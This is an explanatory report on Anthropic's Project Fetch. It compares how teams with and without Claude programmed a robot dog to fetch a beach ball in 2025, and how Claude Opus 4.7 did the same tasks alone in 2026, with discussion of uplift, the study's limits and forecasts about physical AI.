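# Project Fetch: Anthropic's test of how much Claude helps people program a robot dog

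## What Project Fetch asked and how the day was set up

In Project Fetch, Anthropic tested how much its AI model, Claude, helps non-roboticists get an unfamiliar robot to do a simple physical job. In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees spent a day in a warehouse trying to get robot dogs to fetch beach balls, four with access to Claude and four without. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), published on 12 November, reports the results. A follow-up, *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), describes a repeat with a newer model and no human team.

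The team with Claude finished the tasks that both teams completed in about half the time, but neither team got its robot to fetch the ball on its own. In the 2026 repeat, Claude Opus 4.7 did the tasks the teams had completed about 20 times faster than the faster team, but it couldn't get the robot to fetch the ball on its own either. Both tests involved writing software for a robot that could already walk, which is much easier than controlling a robot's legs.

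Some press reports date the trial to August 2024. Anthropic made the same mistake in the first version of the 2026 post and corrected it on the day of publication. The trial could not have happened in 2024 because the team with Claude used Claude Opus 4.1, which did not exist yet.

The experiment came from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the company's models for potential risks. Logan Graham, a member of the team, explained the motive in WIRED's *Anthropic's Claude Takes Control of a Robot Dog* (2025). Graham suspects that AI models will next begin to act on the physical world, and that they will need robots to do it. Graham thought the models of 2025 could not yet take full control of a robot but later ones might, and that watching how people use a model to program robots is a way to prepare. Project Vend, an earlier Anthropic experiment, had put Claude in charge of a small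 shop in the company's office and relied on people for all the physical work, whereas Project Fetch used robots.

### Uplift, and why Anthropic measures it

The 2025 trial was an uplift study. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model, give both groups the same tasks and measure the difference in performance, which is the uplift. Random assignment matters because people who choose to work with AI may differ in skill or enthusiasm from those who don't, and letting participants choose their group would mix those differences with the effect of the model. Anthropic had already used the method extensively in its work on AI and biological risk.

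Uplift directly measures how useful a model is to a person today. Anthropic also treats it as a forecast. The company says that "uplift often precedes autonomy," meaning that when a model helps people with some kind of work, later models can often do that work alone. Its main example is programming, where people used to give a model fragments of code to debug and now give it whole tasks. Ilie and colleagues add a middle step between uplift and autonomy, in which people help the model, and report that cybersecurity went through the same sequence.

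This is a generalisation from a few fields, all digital, and an uplift study cannot confirm it. When a person and a model succeed together, we cannot tell from the result how much the model contributed, because the person may have plugged in a cable, chosen between two approaches or noticed that the robot had gone the wrong way. To find out whether the model could manage alone, researchers have to test it without a person. Anthropic did so twice, once before the trial and again in 2026.

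### The robot and the levels of control

The robot was a Go2, a four-legged machine from the Chinese company Unitree. WIRED reports that it costs $16,900, cheap for a robot of this kind, and that industrial customers typically use it for remote inspections and security patrols. It walks by itself but generally needs a person with a controller, or commands from other software, to direct where it goes.

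How hard a robot is to program depends largely on the level at which one commands it. In *Claude plays robotics*, a later Anthropic study that used the same type of robot, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models at several levels. At the lowest level, software must coordinate the motors by setting the turning force at each of the Go2's twelve joints. Gravity and momentum constantly act on the body, and a tiny error can make the robot fall if it isn't corrected immediately. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling the legs in real time would take about 83 commands per second.

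The next level up is a walking controller, software that does this work continuously. An engineer can write one by hand or train a neural network to do the job by reinforcement learning. The network tries movements, usually in simulation, and receives a score for each attempt. Robotics researchers call a network trained this way a policy. Walking controllers are widely available for commercial four-legged robots, and the Go2 has walking built in.

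With a walking controller, a person or a program only needs to send movement commands that set how fast the robot goes forward, goes sideways and turns. The controller works out what the legs must do. The program that sends the commands might be a few lines that make the robot go forward when someone presses a key, or something much larger that reads the camera, looks for a ball and steers towards it.

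Every task in Project Fetch belonged to these top two levels. Ilie and colleagues state that none of the tasks involved the harder, low-level parts of robot control, so nobody had to teach the robot to walk. The work was mostly software engineering, but much could still go wrong. For example, there are several ways to connect a computer to this robot, and the online information about them varies in accuracy.

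Four further ideas come up throughout the experiment.

A lidar sensor measures distances by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. It builds a map of the surfaces around the robot from these measurements. The Go2 has a lidar sensor as well as a video camera.

Localisation means working out where the robot is relative to where it was before. The robot needs a program that combines its sensor readings to keep track of its position. Without one, it may reach the ball and have no record of the way back.

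Object detection means finding a particular thing in a camera image. For Project Fetch, this required a program that could report where the beach ball was in the image, so that other software could turn the robot towards it.

Closed-loop control means repeatedly acting, observing the result and using the observation to correct the next action. Open-loop control carries out a command without checking the result. Team Claude, Anthropic's name for the group with access to the model, used open-loop control when it told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds. The other team's table was less than five metres away, and the robot kept walking towards it until the organiser grabbed it and switched it off.

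Fetching a beach ball requires closed-loop control. The robot has no hand, so it has to push the ball, and a slightly crooked nudge sends a light ball off at an angle. Whoever is steering must see that the ball has gone off course, judge how the last push caused the error, find the ball again and push differently. People are good at this after some practice.

### Eight volunteers and eight tasks

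Anthropic recruited eight of its own researchers and engineers. None had extensive experience with robots, though the group had some experience with Lego robotics from school. Anthropic randomly assigned four to Team Claude and four to Team Claude-less. Each member of Team Claude worked with their own instance of the model. Team Claude-less could search the internet and write code but had no AI assistance.

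The design limits how much can be concluded from the results. Random assignment evens out differences in skill only when there are many participants, and with four people on each team, one unusually good programmer could change the outcome. Each team also worked together and produced one set of results, so the trial is a single comparison between two groups. Anthropic acknowledges the small sample.

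All eight employees used Claude every day in their normal work, so Team Claude needed no time to learn the tool, and Team Claude-less had to work without something it was used to having. Anthropic expects that the gap between the teams would be narrower for people less familiar with AI, because novices with Claude would be slower to benefit and those without it would not be losing a tool they relied on. The trial therefore probably overstates what a newcomer would gain from Claude in a single day.

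The day had three stages of increasing difficulty, all centered on getting the ball back to a patch of fake grass. Anthropic numbered them Phase One to Phase Three, but it later subtitled the 2026 repeat "Phase two". To avoid confusion, this report calls them the manual, programmed and autonomous stages.

In the manual stage, the teams steered the robot with the manufacturer's controls to get a feel for the hardware. Anthropic expected no uplift because there was nothing for Claude to do. One team had a standalone controller and the other used a phone app, so a difference in time at this stage may reflect the different controls.

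In the programmed stage, the teams could no longer use those controls. They had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its camera and lidar, write a program to move it, and then use that program to steer it and bring the ball back. Anthropic thought Claude might begin to provide an advantage at this stage. In the autonomous stage, the robot had to find and fetch the ball under the control of software alone. Anthropic expected Claude to help with this too.

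Within these stages, the organisers scored eight tasks, recording whether each team finished and how long it took. Ilie and colleagues list steps that add up to eight if the two sensors count separately and writing the control program and fetching with it count as two tasks.

| | Task | What the team had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch with the manufacturer's controls | Steer the robot by hand and bring the ball back to the fake grass |
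| 2 | Connect to the camera | Get video from the robot onto a laptop |
| 3 | Connect to the lidar | Get usable distance readings onto a laptop |
| 4 | Write a control program | Produce software that moves the robot on a person's command |
| 5 | Fetch with that program | Steer the robot through the new software and bring the ball back |
| 6 | Localise the robot | Plot its path relative to its earlier positions |
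| 7 | Detect the ball | Write a program that finds the beach ball |
| 8 | Fetch autonomously | Combine the parts so that the robot brings the ball back with nobody steering |

The tasks differ in size and kind. The first needs no programming, the second and third mostly involve finding the right way to connect, and the eighth depends on most of the earlier tasks. The number of tasks completed is therefore only a rough measure of a team's progress, and the times for individual tasks are more informative.

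### Why a robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic chose the task partly for practical reasons. It could not easily take its staff away from their work for more than a day, so the task had to be hard enough to fill that day but easy enough for both teams to make progress. If both teams got stuck at the start, the results would not show whether the model helped. Fetching a ball met both conditions because it could be set at several levels of difficulty, from steering the robot by hand to full autonomy.

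Project Fetch also built on an earlier test. Before releasing a model, Anthropic checks whether it could carry out AI research by itself, because such a model might speed up AI development so much that the company's methods of assessing risk can't keep up. In one of these checks, the model has to train a controller for a simulated four-legged robot by reinforcement learning, within a limited training budget. Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4's results in the model's system card, the document on abilities and risks that accompanies a release. On a scale where 1 is the threshold set from experts' work, Claude Opus 4 scored 1.25 in one run but generally stayed well below 1. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.08. Anthropic concluded that Claude could not yet do the job truly autonomously, which made robotics suitable for a trial that combined the model with people. There was also room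 for improvement, so the trial would be worth repeating with later models.

That room shrank quickly, at least in simulation. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives best scores of 1.302 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.005 for Claude Opus 4.1, the model used in the warehouse. It lists 0.769 for Claude Opus 4, lower than the score in that model's own card, which suggests how much a best score can vary between sets of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median run was still well below the threshold, but Claude Opus 4.5's passed it. Anthropic reported best scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 19.48 and 19.16 on two variants, using an unscaled measure with a threshold of 12. The company equates that threshold with four hours of human work. It judged the set of tests that includes this one to be saturated or nearly so, and therefore no longer useful for showing that a model lacks the ability. The test still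 appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that had roughly reached the company's benchmark thresholds for ruling out autonomous research ability. The scores for models up to and including Claude Opus 4.5 come from the easier variants of the test.

In the simulated test, the model has to produce the controller that moves the robot's legs, whereas the robot in the warehouse trial already had one. The difficulties in the warehouse were connecting to a real machine, reading its sensors and coping with a ball that rolls away. A high score in the simulation is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do in the warehouse.

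Before bringing in the volunteers, Anthropic therefore also had Claude Opus 4.1 try the real tasks alone. It could not do them. According to Ilie and colleagues, it got stuck working out how to connect to the robot, a preliminary step that later held up the team without Claude too.

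## The trial with two teams: what Claude's help changed

Claude Opus 4.1 could not get past the connection step alone, so Team Claude's results in the warehouse were the joint work of four people and the model. Anthropic credits Team Claude with completing seven of the eight tasks and Team Claude-less with six. Both teams got data from the camera and the lidar, wrote a control program, localised the robot, and steered it to bring the ball back, once with the manufacturer's controls and once with their own software. Only Team Claude wrote a program that detected the ball, and neither team completed the autonomous fetch.

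The teams differed by only one task out of eight, but their times were much further apart. Anthropic's 2026 post gives total times for four of the tasks that both teams finished: the camera, the lidar, the control program and localisation. Team Claude took 181 minutes and Team Claude-less took 361. Including ball detection brings Team Claude's total to 264 minutes, so that task took it about 83 minutes.

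These totals add up the times for separate tasks, so they don't measure how long each team worked. Team Claude-less kept one person on the lidar until near the end of the day while the other three moved on to the autonomous stage, so its lidar and localisation times probably overlap. Team Claude's members also worked in parallel. "Half the time" therefore compares only these totals, and the difference in hours of human work could be smaller or larger.

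### Connecting to the robot

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The teams had to experiment because there were several possible methods and the advice online was unreliable. Trying a method takes time, and when it fails, a newcomer can't easily tell whether the method itself is wrong or just one of the settings.

Team Claude worked through the options more efficiently and avoided some of the bad advice. Team Claude-less believed an incorrect claim, ruled out the easiest method too early, and still had no connection at the lunch break. The organisers gave the team a hint after watching it struggle for quite some time.

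The lidar caused a second long delay. Team Claude-less had video by then and could carry on with other tasks, but the person working on the lidar didn't get usable data until near the end of the day.

Anthropic concludes that humans and AI both find it surprisingly difficult to connect to hardware and understand it when they want to affect the physical world through code. Claude failed at the same step before the trial, which supports this conclusion. Its failure also suggests that the people on Team Claude contributed something important to the connection, though the results don't show what.

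How much Claude helped must also depend on how confusing this robot was to connect to. If there had been one clear, accurate manual, Team Claude-less might have connected early in the morning, and the two totals would have been much closer. The trial is better evidence that Claude helps people through a poorly documented setup than that it doubles their speed at robotics in general.

### Where the team without Claude was faster

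Once it had a video connection, Team Claude-less wrote its control program faster than Team Claude did. It also localised its robot faster. Both comparisons leave out something important.

Team Claude's control program took longer to write but was considerably easier to use, because it showed the operator live video from the robot's point of view. Team Claude-less had to steer by intermittent still images, a serious handicap with a light ball because the operator needs to see immediately where each push sends it. Both programs counted equally as finished in the scoring, so Team Claude's extra work showed up only as a longer completion time.

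Team Claude's members tried several approaches to localisation in parallel. By about the time Team Claude-less finished this task, one of these approaches was nearly working, but the coordinates on the plot were flipped, which is usually a small bug to fix. The team nevertheless switched to another member's completely different approach, failed to get that working, and then returned to the first one and corrected the coordinates.

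Claude's help may have contributed to that detour. When a model can quickly produce a second solution, starting again seems easy, and people who didn't write the first solution may not see how close it is to working. But teams without AI also abandon good solutions, and one episode isn't enough to establish that Claude was the cause.

### More code and more side projects

Team Claude wrote 10,309 lines of code, about nine times as many as Team Claude-less, which wrote 1,136. Some of the extra code produced better software, as with the live video. Some came from parallel attempts at the same task, and some from side projects.

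One of these side projects was a set of alternative ways to control the robot. The team's main program used laptop keys, but one member also built a controller that accepted ordinary language, so a person could tell the robot to walk forward, walk backward or do push-ups. None of the eight tasks required this. Anthropic says some of the code was arguably a distraction, but that such exploration might be good outside a competition because it often leads to innovation.

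The amount of code is therefore a poor measure of what Claude contributed. In the 2026 repeat, Claude Opus 4.7 needed about a tenth as much code as Team Claude for most of the same tasks, which suggests that those tasks didn't require much of Team Claude's code.

Claude's help also did not prevent mistakes in the commands people gave the robot. Claude had written most of Team Claude's control program, but the robot headed for the other team's table because the people had misjudged how far it would go at the speed and duration they chose. The program had no way to stop the robot before it reached an obstacle.

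The ball detector had a similar problem. The organisers had arbitrarily given Team Claude a green ball, and the team trained its detector to look specifically for green balls. It worked well in testing, but when someone put the ball on the patch of green fake grass where it had to end up, the robot couldn't find it at first. Anthropic attributes this to how specifically the people on the team chose to define the goal, and expects an AI system working on its own to face the same difficulty.

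Team Claude got most of the way to autonomous fetching. By the end of the day, its robot could find the ball, walk to it and move it around without anyone steering, but it could not control the ball well enough to bring it back. The team ran out of time before solving this closed-loop part of the task, so the trial doesn't show whether another day would have been enough.

### What the recordings show

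Anthropic recorded all the participants for a video about the experiment and later used the audio to compare the teams' conversations. Claude wrote a program that counted words from lists associated with positive emotion, negative emotion and confusion, a standard approach in psychology. The program also estimated how often each team asked questions.

Team Claude-less used more negative language throughout the day, as the observers had also noticed. But Anthropic found no statistically significant difference in net emotion, the share of positive words minus the share of negative words, so the gap could plausibly be due to chance. Team Claude-less was excited when things finally worked, especially when it got its robot to do acrobatics, and Team Claude was disappointed at the end when it saw that it would not finish. The claim that Team Claude was happier therefore rests partly on the observers'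 impressions, since the word counts support only the narrower claim that Team Claude-less sounded more negative.

Team Claude-less also expressed confusion at twice the rate of Team Claude and asked 44% more questions. Consistent with this, observers noticed that after some initial discussion, each member of Team Claude worked mainly with their own instance of Claude, while the members of Team Claude-less planned together in more depth and consulted one another more often. Anthropic suggests that Team Claude-less may have been more engaged and connected, but adds that this need not be a lasting effect of AI help. The Claude of 2025 was designed mainly to work with one person, and developers could design a model to divide up work and pass information between team members.

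A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the recordings captured only speech, and people normally type their questions to Claude. The analysis would have missed "why can't I see any lidar data?" if a member of Team Claude typed it, but counted it if someone on the other team asked it aloud. The 44% therefore shows that Team Claude-less asked more questions aloud, but the team may not have asked more overall. The comparison of confusion has the same problem.

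Word counting generally ignores context, so a program may count "not bad" as negative. People whose software keeps failing will also say words like "wrong" and "problem" even when they are calm. Anthropic says that Team Claude-less's morale suffered when the other team's robot walked towards its table while the team was still struggling to connect. Some of its negative language may have come from that incident rather than from working without Claude.

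### Speed and understanding

Participants on both teams guessed that Team Claude-less would do better if they were quizzed on the robot's software library, the ready-made code they used to control it. Anthropic did not give them a quiz. Some members of Team Claude-less also said the day made them feel that their coding skills had become less sharp, and all four said it was strange to work without Claude. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with the model, had come out only six months earlier.

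A randomised study from Anthropic later tested this guess in a different setting. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help with the tasks, but nobody could use AI in the quiz that followed. The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). If AI made no difference to learning, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance in about 1% of such studies (p = 0.010). The difference in task completion time was not statistically significant.

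The largest gap was in questions about debugging. The developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned more. Team Claude-less also spent much of its day running into errors and fixing them without AI.

The way people used the assistant also mattered. Four developers who left all the coding to it finished fastest, averaging 19.5 minutes, and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are very small, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the results may partly reflect differences between the developers themselves.

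The study makes the participants' guess more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because its assistant was a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and its tasks took minutes instead of a day. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of learning with tools that do more of the coding themselves, because people then spend less time thinking about what to ask. But Team Claude got its robot working much earlier, which gave the team more time to learn from using it.

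This may not matter to a team that only needs the robot to work once, but it matters more if the same people must later repair the software or judge whether it is safe to run.

### How much two teams can show

Once one person found a way to connect to the robot dog, the whole team could use it, so the trial has only one result with Claude and one without.

This trial didn't measure how much two teams differ when neither has Claude, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from Claude. Two such teams might easily have been hours apart if one picked the easiest connection method and the other ruled it out. Claude may well be why Team Claude avoided this mistake, but a team member may also have made a good or lucky choice.

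The recordings don't solve this problem, because all the words the program counted came from just two conversations. The counts can show that these conversations differed, but not that other teams with Claude would also sound less negative. Remarks within one conversation also aren't independent, because a team that is stuck is often still stuck half an hour later. A statistical test that treats them as independent makes a difference look more certain than it is.

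Earlier studies of AI help with programming have had mixed results. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which developers with a coding assistant finished a task 55.5% faster, and a study by Becker and colleagues in which AI slowed expert programmers on longer tasks.

Some of the trial's other flaws have a more predictable effect. The hint almost certainly made the measured gap smaller, since Team Claude-less would probably have taken even longer to connect without it. Something similar happened in Shen and Tamkin's study. In their 20-person pilot, the group with AI was significantly faster, partly because people in the other group got stuck on Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio. The researchers then added syntax hints, and in the main study the difference in time was no longer significant. The pilot and the main study had different participants, so the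 hints may not fully explain the change.

Comparing times only on tasks that both teams finished also favours Team Claude-less, because it leaves out ball detection, which that team never completed.

All the participants used Claude daily, which probably shifted the ratio in the opposite direction from the hint. We can't tell from the results which effect was larger, so we can't adjust the two-to-one ratio up or down.

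The organisers also knew which team had Claude, and they decided when to step in. Like the participants, they worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The only reported hint went to the team without Claude, so there is no sign that the organisers favoured Team Claude, but a more rigorous trial would set the rules for hints in advance.

Besides the small sample, Anthropic notes that the volunteers were a convenience sample, the work lasted only one day, and the tasks were "academically interesting but practically trivial." It also says the trial did not test whether Claude could do robotics work from start to finish.

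## The 2026 repeat: Claude programs the robot without a team

For the 2026 repeat, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 program the robot dog with no team to help it. The model worked in Claude Code, which let it write programs, run commands on a laptop and read the results. Anthropic ran the experiment three times with the model at maximum effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons before acting.

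The 2026 repeat left out two of the original eight tasks. Claude could not use a handheld controller, and Anthropic did not time a person fetching the ball with the control program Claude wrote, though it confirmed that the program worked. Anthropic timed each of the other six tasks, from connecting to the camera to the autonomous fetch, and judged the quality of the results without a numerical score.

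A researcher plugged the laptop into the robot, entered the opening prompt, approved commands and approved each move to the next task. None of this was programming, but some of it may have helped Claude. Plugging in the laptop may have solved part of the problem of how to connect, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the 2025 teams started with a cable in place. By approving a move to the next task, the researcher also let Claude know that its last result was good enough. Waiting for approvals would have added to Claude's time.

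Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. The company also tried Claude Mythos Preview, a model from a more capable class, but did not report its results. According to a footnote, comparing it with other models would have been unfair because of how Anthropic had set up the experiment and how its computers were running Mythos Preview for users. The repeat therefore doesn't show the best that Anthropic's models could do in June 2026.

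### Five tasks in twelve minutes

Claude took a total of 9 minutes 35 seconds on the four tasks that both teams had finished. Team Claude had taken 181 minutes, 18.9 times as long, and Team Claude-less had taken 361 minutes, 37.7 times as long.

With ball detection included, Claude averaged 12 minutes 7 seconds over the three runs, against 264 minutes for Team Claude. The ratio is about 21.8, so Anthropic's headline figure of "about 20 times faster" fits both totals. Claude was also at least ten times faster on every task that either team had completed.

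Claude was faster partly because it quickly found the best of several ways to read the robot's sensors, a choice both teams had struggled with. Much of its code also worked the first time, so it spent less time debugging.

Claude wrote 1,045 lines of code, nearly as many as the 1,136 from Team Claude-less. That team evidently spent less than half of its six hours of task time typing. It spent much of the time working out which code to write and why the last attempt had failed, and Claude mostly skipped this work.

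METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found a similar pattern. Its regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. METR says this is because agents often write working code in one go, look up fewer things and produce code faster. The gap in Anthropic's test was much larger, at 19 times, probably in part because its volunteers were using an unfamiliar kind of machine, while METR's human times come from skilled professionals working in their own fields.

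Claude made one poor choice in defaulting to an outdated object detection algorithm to find the beach ball, though it worked around the algorithm's shortcomings and got an effective detector. Anthropic thinks this choice is probably why one of the three ball detection runs took much longer than the others. Claude's times on the other tasks varied little between runs. Ball detection still took about two and a half minutes (the five-task total minus the four-task total), compared with roughly 83 minutes for Team Claude.

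### Why it still could not fetch the ball

Claude got about as far with the autonomous fetch as Team Claude had. It could position the robot with the ball between it and the patch of fake grass, then make the robot knock the ball towards the grass. It could not control the ball after that. Its attempts at closed-loop correction were clumsy, and the ball never reached the patch.

There are two ways to close this loop, and both are hard. In one, the model looks at each camera image and chooses the next movement itself, which makes response time a serious problem. In Berman and colleagues' tests, a typical response to one or two images took 5 to 15 seconds without extended reasoning. At high reasoning settings, Opus 4.7 usually took 15 to 60 seconds and sometimes up to three minutes. A ball rolling at half a metre per second covers 2.5 metres in five seconds, so even a fast response would be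 based on the ball's old position.

The other way is to write a program that tracks the ball and steers the robot without calling the model each time. Such a program can react in a fraction of a second, but its author has to work out in advance how the robot should respond to each kind of error. That depends on how a light ball moves when a walking robot bumps into it, which is hard to predict without many trials. The robot could also wait for the ball to stop before each push, which would ease the time pressure, but every push would still have to be accurate enough to bring the ball closer to the grass.

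Opus 4.7 handled some kinds of correction better than others. Berman and colleagues gave models a simulated robot dog whose turns sometimes fell short, and scored whether the model noticed this from the camera image and corrected it. Opus 4.7 scored 24 percentage points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. But this task is more forgiving of delay than following a rolling ball, which keeps moving while the model decides what to do.

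A researcher at Anthropic with more robotics experience than the 2025 volunteers programmed the robot to fetch the ball autonomously, so the robot can do the task even though it has no hand. Anthropic does not report how long the researcher took or whether Claude helped.

Anthropic thinks it very likely that the Claude models of the time could also succeed with more time and more scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). The researcher's success makes this plausible, but the repeat did not test it. Anthropic also says it will watch whether models can fetch the ball as quickly and reliably as they did the other tasks.

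### Automation is not uplift

The 2025 trial measured uplift, which is how much Claude helps people do the job. The 2026 repeat had no teams to compare, so it measured how much of the job Claude can do by itself (automation).

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction between uplift studies and benchmarks, which score a model's own output. The repeat is closer to a benchmark, with the teams' 2025 times as the human standard.

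*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) distinguishes how much a model helps people from how much people add to the model's work. Let *T* be the average result when people and a model work together, *H* the result for people alone and *A* the result for the model alone, with higher numbers better. Uplift is *T* − *H*. What people add is *T* − *A*, which can be negative even when uplift is large. In Project Fetch, Anthropic has measured *A* for Opus 4.7 but not *T*.

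| Who programmed the robot | Total time for the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Team without AI, 2025 | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 alone, 2025 | Got stuck connecting to the robot |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested |

The last row can't be filled in by assumption, because a team with Opus 4.7 might need more than ten minutes. The team could enter the same prompt and wait, but people don't always leave a model alone when that would be best. They may stop it to discuss an approach, or replace a good solution with a worse one.

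*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration on other tasks, finds that people with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 measured effects. For the 171 effects that could also be compared with AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Results varied widely between studies. Khosravi and Huo found that clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the model alone in all six medical settings they examined. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, people and AI together did better than either alone.

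A team with Opus 4.7 might therefore be slower than the model on the five programming tasks and still get more done overall. The 2025 volunteers could manually steer the robot to bring the ball back, but Claude could not. If they had had a working control program after a few minutes, they would have had most of the day left to work on the autonomous fetch. Anthropic notes that a person controlling the robot may still do better than the model on some tasks.

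Measuring the uplift from Opus 4.7 properly would take two new teams, one with the model and one without AI. Comparing a new Claude team's time with the 361 minutes from 2025 would not isolate the model's effect, because the people would also be different. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together, but warns that differences in participants' skills make such trials hard to compare over time.

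Finding people for the team without AI is also getting harder. METR (2026) began a study of experienced software developers in August 2025, the same month as the warehouse trial, and found that more of them were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR concluded that its data probably understated the speedup from AI. It is considering remedies that include short, intensive experiments and fixed tasks, both of which Project Fetch already had. Anthropic doesn't say why it didn't bring back any teams.

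### How far the comparison with the teams holds

The teams spent a lot of time learning, most of which an engineer who had connected to a Go2 before would have skipped. Nobody timed such an engineer, but if one had needed a fifth of Team Claude's time, or about 36 minutes for the four tasks, Claude would have been nearly four times as fast as that engineer, compared with 19 times as fast as Team Claude. The published ratio compares Claude with capable programmers who were new to robots, so it doesn't apply to roboticists.

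Anthropic had also broken the job into steps. The comparison with the teams was fair, because they worked through the same steps, but the test was easier than a real project, where someone must work out that the robot needs a localisation program and decide when that program is good enough. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks than on well-specified ones. Claude failed only the autonomous fetch, the task Anthropic had broken down the least.

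Another possible concern is that Claude's training data included a description of the original experiment, which Anthropic made public in November 2025. Such a description probably wouldn't have helped much, because the published account says that one connection method was easiest but does not name it.

Three runs show that the result was not a single lucky attempt, but they can't establish high reliability. A system that succeeds 70% of the time would succeed in all three runs about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

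All three runs also used one type of robot, so they don't show how Claude would do with a robot that has worse documentation, different sensors or no built-in walking controller. Berman and colleagues found that a model's score depends as much on the robot's body and the control interface as on the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single study as evidence about its own configuration, and that advice applies to Project Fetch too.

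The comparison between the two Claude models is more reliable than the ratio because it doesn't depend on how fast the volunteers were. In August 2025, Opus 4.1 could not get past connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Opus 4.7 connected, read both sensors and finished the other three programming tasks, in all three runs. Anthropic says it had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics and attributes the progress to general scaling.

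Some of the improvement may come from a better setup. Anthropic gives few details of the 2025 attempt. It doesn't say how long Opus 4.1 had or whether a researcher had plugged in the laptop, and Claude Code may have improved since then. But a better setup alone is unlikely to explain how Claude went from failing at the first step to finishing five tasks in twelve minutes.

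## Anthropic's conclusions about the physical world, and later tests of them

Anthropic drew wider conclusions from the two Project Fetch tests, mostly with caveats. Later tests of other robots and newer models provide evidence about several of these conclusions.

Anthropic held that uplift often precedes autonomy, and in November 2025 it applied this view to hardware. It predicted that frontier models would soon be able to work with "previously unknown pieces of hardware." It gave no date and called the timelines unclear, partly because trial and error in the physical world may slow progress. It also said that controlling existing hardware is different from designing, building and improving new hardware.

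Anthropic linked this forecast to automated AI research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of more capable models, included a threshold for models that can do AI research by themselves. Anthropic said in 2025 that its models had not reached this threshold, but that if they came close, it would need to monitor robotics for possible "abrupt improvement." Since Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic can no longer use its benchmarks to show that its models are far from the threshold.

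In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that "we are plausibly entering the early era of physical agentic AI," in which models act on the world through machines. It compared this to programming, where models first used existing editing tools and later began to build their own. Anthropic expects models to use off-the-shelf robots with relative ease, at least for limited purposes, and thinks it would be unwise to rule out that they will later make their own hardware tools. But it also said that models are far from solving robotics and may face substantial barriers to writing their own control policies or designing robots.

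Forecasts about robots have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every South Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Anthropic's forecast is narrower, because it only requires models to operate machines that people already make. Opus 4.7 arguably met part of it seven months later by connecting to the Go2, but the Go2 isn't really unknown hardware, since it is a commercial product with plenty of online documentation.

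### Connecting to robots and supervising them

Later evidence most clearly supports Anthropic's conclusion about connecting to hardware. *VICTR*, a November 2026 paper on robot control, reports a pilot study in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a pair of robot arms. Astra first wrote its own control program, which connected to the robot, sent it target positions 30 times a second and enforced safety stops. The teams did similar work in the programmed stage, although Astra could use a command channel the researchers already had.

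Anthropic has also tried to make connecting to hardware easier for every model. Its Model Hardware Standard gives each device a driver with simple commands such as "read" and "write", and a file listing the device's capabilities and safety limits for the model. Anthropic says this cuts the work of integrating laboratory or factory equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. According to *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (Forlini, 2026), the research preview opened to a small group of companies on 27 August and works with any developer's model.

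If manufacturers adopt the standard widely, much of the confusion that took up Team Claude-less's morning would disappear. A model would then need less skill to connect to a new machine, but it would still have to understand what the machine was doing. When foam in protein samples caused errors at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to recognize that the problem was physical, not a software bug.

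Phillip Isola of MIT thinks easy connection between models and robots could matter more than any single robot's skill. Most robots today run their software on board, and engineers adapt it to each type of robot, which makes progress slow and deliberate. Isola (2026) points out in *Robot-Use Agents* that a general model running in a data centre could instead control any robot with an internet connection. Existing robots could then gain new abilities through a software update, without new sensors or motors. Isola adds that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems, respond slowly and may be vulnerable to hacking.

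Models also do better when they supervise another controller. Berman and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm in a kitchen, on tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. They paired each language model with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network trained to turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept it, change it or replace it.

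Every language model completed far more tasks this way than by controlling the arm directly, but all of them did worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview did worse than the older Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overrode MolmoAct too often. Similarly, in the studies of people working with AI, the combination often does worse than the better partner alone.

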